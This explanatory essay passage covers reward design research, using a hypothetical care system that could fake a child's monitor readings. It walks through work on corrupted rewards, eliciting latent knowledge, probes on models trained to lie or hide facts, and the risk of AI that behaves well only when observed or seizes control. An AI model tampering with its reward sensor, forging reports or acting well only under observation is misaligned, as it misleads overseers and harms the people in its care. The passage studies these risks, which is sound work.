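*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot who both receive the same reward. The designer writes down a set of possible reward functions, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are what the person and the robot do, and $\theta$ specifies what the person wants. The designer also gives each $\theta$ an initial probability. The person knows $\theta$, but the robot has to work it out from what the person does. If the robot sees someone make coffee every morning, it should want that person to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

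Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot what they value. In one of the paper's examples, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and each staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. If the person did that here, a robot that assumes people act as if they were working alone would conclude only that paperclips are worth more than staples. If it started out thinking that every value of $\theta$ was equally likely, it would estimate a paperclip's worth at about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 in total. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.04, but the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

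Solving such games takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster method that also drops the assumption that the person acts rationally. In the paper's larger problems, the person's best strategy still involved teaching, and the robot interpreted the person's actions as lessons.

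The care system can treat its monitor in the same way. Suppose it has neglected the child so far and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the child is well. The monitor is right 95% of the time, whether the child is well or ill. After a good reading, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{well} \mid \text{good reading}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 0.68.$$

As in Hibbard's design, the system gains nothing by forcing a good reading, because the probability stays at 0.1. But this protection depends on the system knowing what it did to the monitor.

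| What the system did | What it assumes about the monitor | Its estimate that the child is well | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the monitor alone | Right 95% of the time | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Forced a good reading, and knows it | Always shows a good reading | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Forced a good reading by accident | Right 95% of the time | 0.68 | 0.1 |

In the last case, more readings make the system's estimate less accurate. If the system treats three good readings as independent, its estimate rises above 0.99, even though the child is no more likely to be well than before.

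### A written reward as evidence

The designer's formula can also be evidence of what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so her formula doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the formula literally may drive into it. The paper's robot considers where Alice expected it to work. There was no lava there, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour, and Alice may have meant that reward.

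They assume that a designer is more likely to write a formula if it leads to behaviour the designer really wants in the setting the designer has in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\middle|\, \tilde w, \tilde M\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the formula the designer wrote, $w^*$ is the one they meant, and $\tilde M$ is the setting they had in mind. The robot's behaviour is $\xi$, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts its relevant features, such as how much grass the robot crosses. $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer $w^*$ from $\tilde w$.

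Suppose the care system's designer wrote "1 for a good reading" and tested it only on wards where nobody touched the monitors. On those wards, rewarding good readings and rewarding healthy children would have led to the same behaviour, so the system should consider both meanings possible. If it gives each a probability of one half, treating the child scores 0.8 under both. Altering the monitor scores 1 if the designer meant readings and 0.1 if the designer meant the child, for an average of 0.55. The system therefore treats the child, and would alter the monitor only if it were more than about 78% sure that the designer cared only about readings.

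Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also have the robot plan cautiously, giving extra weight to the possible rewards under which a plan does badly. In their simulated world, this worked much better than following the formula literally. A care system that judged each plan by its worst case would never alter the monitor in this example, however sure it was. But it might also refuse a new antibiotic just because no patient on the test wards had taken it. The method also can't recover a reward the designer left out of the list of possibilities.

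### When the evidence is misleading

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses what happens when a system doesn't know how its reward signal goes wrong. It separates the true reward in each state from the reward the agent observes, which may be corrupt. In its example, a cleaning robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. If the robot knows nothing about the sensor, it can't tell whether standing in the shower is very good or the sensor is faulty.

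No agent can do well in general if every combination of true rewards and sensor faults is possible. For any world, we can imagine a second one in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the sensor's fault changes so that the agent observes exactly what it did before. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and if its true reward averages 0.9 in the first, it averages 0.1 in the second.

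Suppose a care system moves the child's bed to the window and the readings improve because sunlight warms a sensor. The system could explain the improvement as sunlight helping the child or as sunlight disturbing the sensor. If both explanations predict the same readings, no number of readings will change their relative probability. A system that starts with a high probability that the sensor is reliable will keep the bed at the window and stop the medicine, even though its goal is the child's health.

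An agent that knows faults are rare can still do badly. Everitt and colleagues construct a worst case in which at most two states are corrupt and the agent tries to maximise true reward. With 20 risky states, its average true reward can be 0.95 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1, because it settles on a state that looks excellent and cannot check whether it is. They conclude that using observed reward as evidence is not a fail-safe solution.

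In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a faulty sensor against. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can also observe each state from a place it knows to be safe, or from enough different places. If reports from at most two places are false, five places are enough, because at least three reports will be true. For example, a nurse at another clinic who examined the child could expose the trouble with the window. But if the system installed the same faulty software update on all five monitors, more than two reports would be false, and a majority vote would give the wrong answer.

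They also suggest that the agent could choose at random among many good-looking states instead of always choosing the one that looks best. If 100 treatments look good and two of them only disturb the sensor, a random choice picks one of those two 2% of the time, while a search for the highest reading might pick one every time. But choosing at random will often miss the best treatment.

### Asking the system what it knows

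In the sunlight case, the system's own model doesn't represent the child as ill. In other cases it might, and the designer could try to base the reward on whatever in that model represents the child's health, rather than on the monitor.

Locating that part of the model is a version of the pointers problem. One proposal is to train a second program, a reporter, that uses the system's internal state to answer plain-language questions such as "Is the child well?" In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center explained why this is difficult, and called the problem eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond that has a camera pointed at it, and the diamond could vanish while the camera still appears to show it.

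However, the designer can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer. A reporter can answer these correctly either by translating the information inside the system or by working out what a doctor would believe after seeing the monitor and the notes. When doctors mislabel a case, only the second method matches the label, so training favours it, much as the rankings favoured the wrong rule in Wentworth's example.

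If the designer rewards the system when an honest reporter says that the child is well, the system has a reason to treat the child. If the reporter instead imitates a doctor, the system has a reason to arrange whatever would convince a doctor, such as a forged report. The designer may not find out which reporter they have until the system fools doctors.

An honest reporter could have an advantage over an imitator if it only has to read off a fact the system already uses, while the imitator has to simulate a doctor. But if the system represents illness very differently from the way people do, translating that representation into human terms might be harder than simulating a doctor.

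In 2022, Burns and colleagues made some progress with language models by looking for a pattern in a model's internal activity that behaves like truth, giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. The method needs no labels from people, so it can't copy their mistakes directly. But other patterns, such as whether a doctor would believe the statement, can meet the same condition. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method may find whatever feature stands out most, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt.

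Other tests use models that researchers have trained to answer wrongly. Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could usually recover the right answer, even on questions harder than those the classifiers were trained on. Roger and colleagues built tests closer to the child's monitor, in which several measurements all indicate success and the task is to tell real success from tampering. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the tests but still made mistakes. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret fact while denying that they knew it, and were often able to extract the fact.

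These results suggest that a model's internal state can contain more accurate information than its answers do. But the researchers knew the truth in every case, so they could check their methods against it. As of 2026, it was still an open question whether the methods would work on facts that nobody can check. Using a reporter as a reward is also much harder than using it as a test, because training pushes the system toward internal states that the reporter scores highly, some of which it may misread.

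### Rewarding what the system thinks

Byrnes has a different reason for wanting the reward to depend on the system's thoughts. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens as a result. Suppose a designer adds a penalty for neglecting the child. The program can apply the penalty only when somebody detects the neglect, so in practice the penalty is for getting caught.

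People's rewards seem to depend on more than what they directly see and hear. Someone can feel terrible on learning that a faraway friend is in pain, even without seeing or hearing the friend. In a note to his reply, Byrnes suggests that the brain's reward function receives information about what the person is thinking. AI researchers already use a few rewards of this kind, such as curiosity rewards, which depend on how new something is to the agent.

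Byrnes explains the idea with a spider. A simple inborn circuit can make the sight of a big spider unpleasant, but no such circuit can detect a spider that a person only believes is behind them. The thought of the hidden spider, however, has a lot in common with the thoughts that accompany a visible one. If the brain learns to predict the circuit's response from those thoughts, and the prediction itself causes a bad feeling, the person will stay wary of a spider they can't see.

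He proposes, tentatively, that sympathy develops in a similar way. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and the brain learns which thoughts go with them. It then applies what it has learned to people who are absent. A designer could try to copy this in the care system:

- write a detector for signs of distress, such as crying or a pained face;
- while the child is in view, train a predictor to guess the detector's output from the system's own thoughts;
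- stop training the predictor when the child is out of view, but keep using it as part of the reward.

It matters that the training stops. Suppose the thought "the child is in pain" produces a reward of −10. If the predictor kept learning while the child was in another room, so the detector registered no distress, it would learn that the thought was a false alarm. If each occasion halved the penalty, ten would reduce it to about −0.01, and the system would have learned not to care about children it can't see.

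If the predictor works, the system finds it unpleasant to consider altering the monitor, because the plan includes the thought of the child being sick despite a good reading, much as the parent is horrified by the idea of the false report. But once the system believed that the child was well, its reward would be high whether or not the belief was true. So the design gives it a reason to avoid plans that it knows will harm the child, but much less reason to investigate bad news. It could also raise its reward by not thinking about the child at all, as people sometimes avoid thinking about suffering.

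The detector could also attach the system's sympathy to the wrong things, such as dolls or cartoons. Byrnes mentions an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but not for people. He also thinks people get a separate reward, perhaps thousands of times a day, when they imagine that others approve of them, and that they experience this reward as pride. A care system with only that reward would want to see itself as a good carer, which is close to wanting a warm glow.

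Byrnes doesn't claim to have a design that works. He says nobody yet knows how this part of the human reward function operates, and his own account needs experimental evidence. Neuroscientists also disagree about how much the brain uses reinforcement learning.

### Parental love as a model

Many people find this approach attractive because it has apparently worked before. The father who wrote that his sons' wellbeing matters more to him than his own suggests that evolution has solved the alignment problem in the special case of parents and children. Nobody trained him by grading his behaviour as a parent, and he doesn't need to know exactly what his sons want to care about them.

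If he is right about himself, a brain that learns from reward can come to want someone else's welfare, and need not end up wanting only its own reward. A designer would still have to work out how to build such a learner. Parents' care develops from inborn responses to babies, hormones and years of contact. A care system would have none of these unless somebody worked out which parts matter and wrote them in.

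The father also says that the solution isn't reliable, because many parents neglect or abuse their children. He describes mothers who act lovingly in public because people expect it, but not at home. Similarly, a designer who trained a system only on how it behaved in front of observers could end up with one that behaves well only when observed.

A parent can neglect a child they love. The woman who stimulated her own brain all day neglected her family while begging for help to stop, and other parents may be ill, exhausted or desperately poor. So a designer whose system wants the child to be well still has a problem, because another drive could overpower that aim.

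Failures might also be harder to contain in AI systems than in families. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have inborn social drives. Suppose that 5% of parents lack them. In a city of 100,000 families, each with one parent and one child, about 5,000 children would be at risk, and teachers, relatives and neighbours could help some of them. If those families instead used copies of one care system, and its design had a 5% chance of having gone wrong, the average number of children at risk would be the same, but there would be a 95% chance that none were at risk and a 5% chance that all of them were. A commenter on the father's essay adds that a very powerful AI, unlike a bad parent, might seize control of the world.

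Parental love is also partial. The father would die for his sons but probably not for his neighbour. A care system this partial to one child might take medicine from the child in the next bed.

Natural selection favoured ancestors whose children survived and had children of their own, not those who only looked like good parents. No parent could fake this success by altering an instrument. The father notes that training an AI on observed behaviour is different. A designer who copied the brain's rewards without so strict a test would have less reason to expect the same result.

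### When the choice hardly matters

Some designers do have a strict test. Suppose the care system can only choose one of several medicines, and a separate clinic tests the child's blood afterwards. The system can't influence the clinic, and the test is right 95% of the time whichever medicine the child took. If the child has probability $p$ of being well, the chance of a good result is

$$0.95p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.$$

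The expected reward rises with $p$, so the medicine most likely to earn a good result is also most likely to cure the child. An 80% chance of recovery gives an expected reward of 0.77, and a 10% chance gives 0.14. A system that wants the good result, one that treats the result as evidence, and one that cares about the child will all choose the same medicine.

Board games and formal mathematics come close to this. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself, and AlphaProof, which learned by writing proofs for a program to check. As long as the system can't change the rules or the checker, it can't get the reward without winning the game or writing a valid proof. So it makes little practical difference whether AlphaZero's goal is to win or to get the signal for winning.

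The designer of the care system could then use a plain measured reward, which is the easiest kind to write. But the test has to cover everything about the child that matters, and the system must have no way to influence the result except through the child's health. Even choosing the day of the blood test would give it some influence, because it could wait until the child happened to be doing better.
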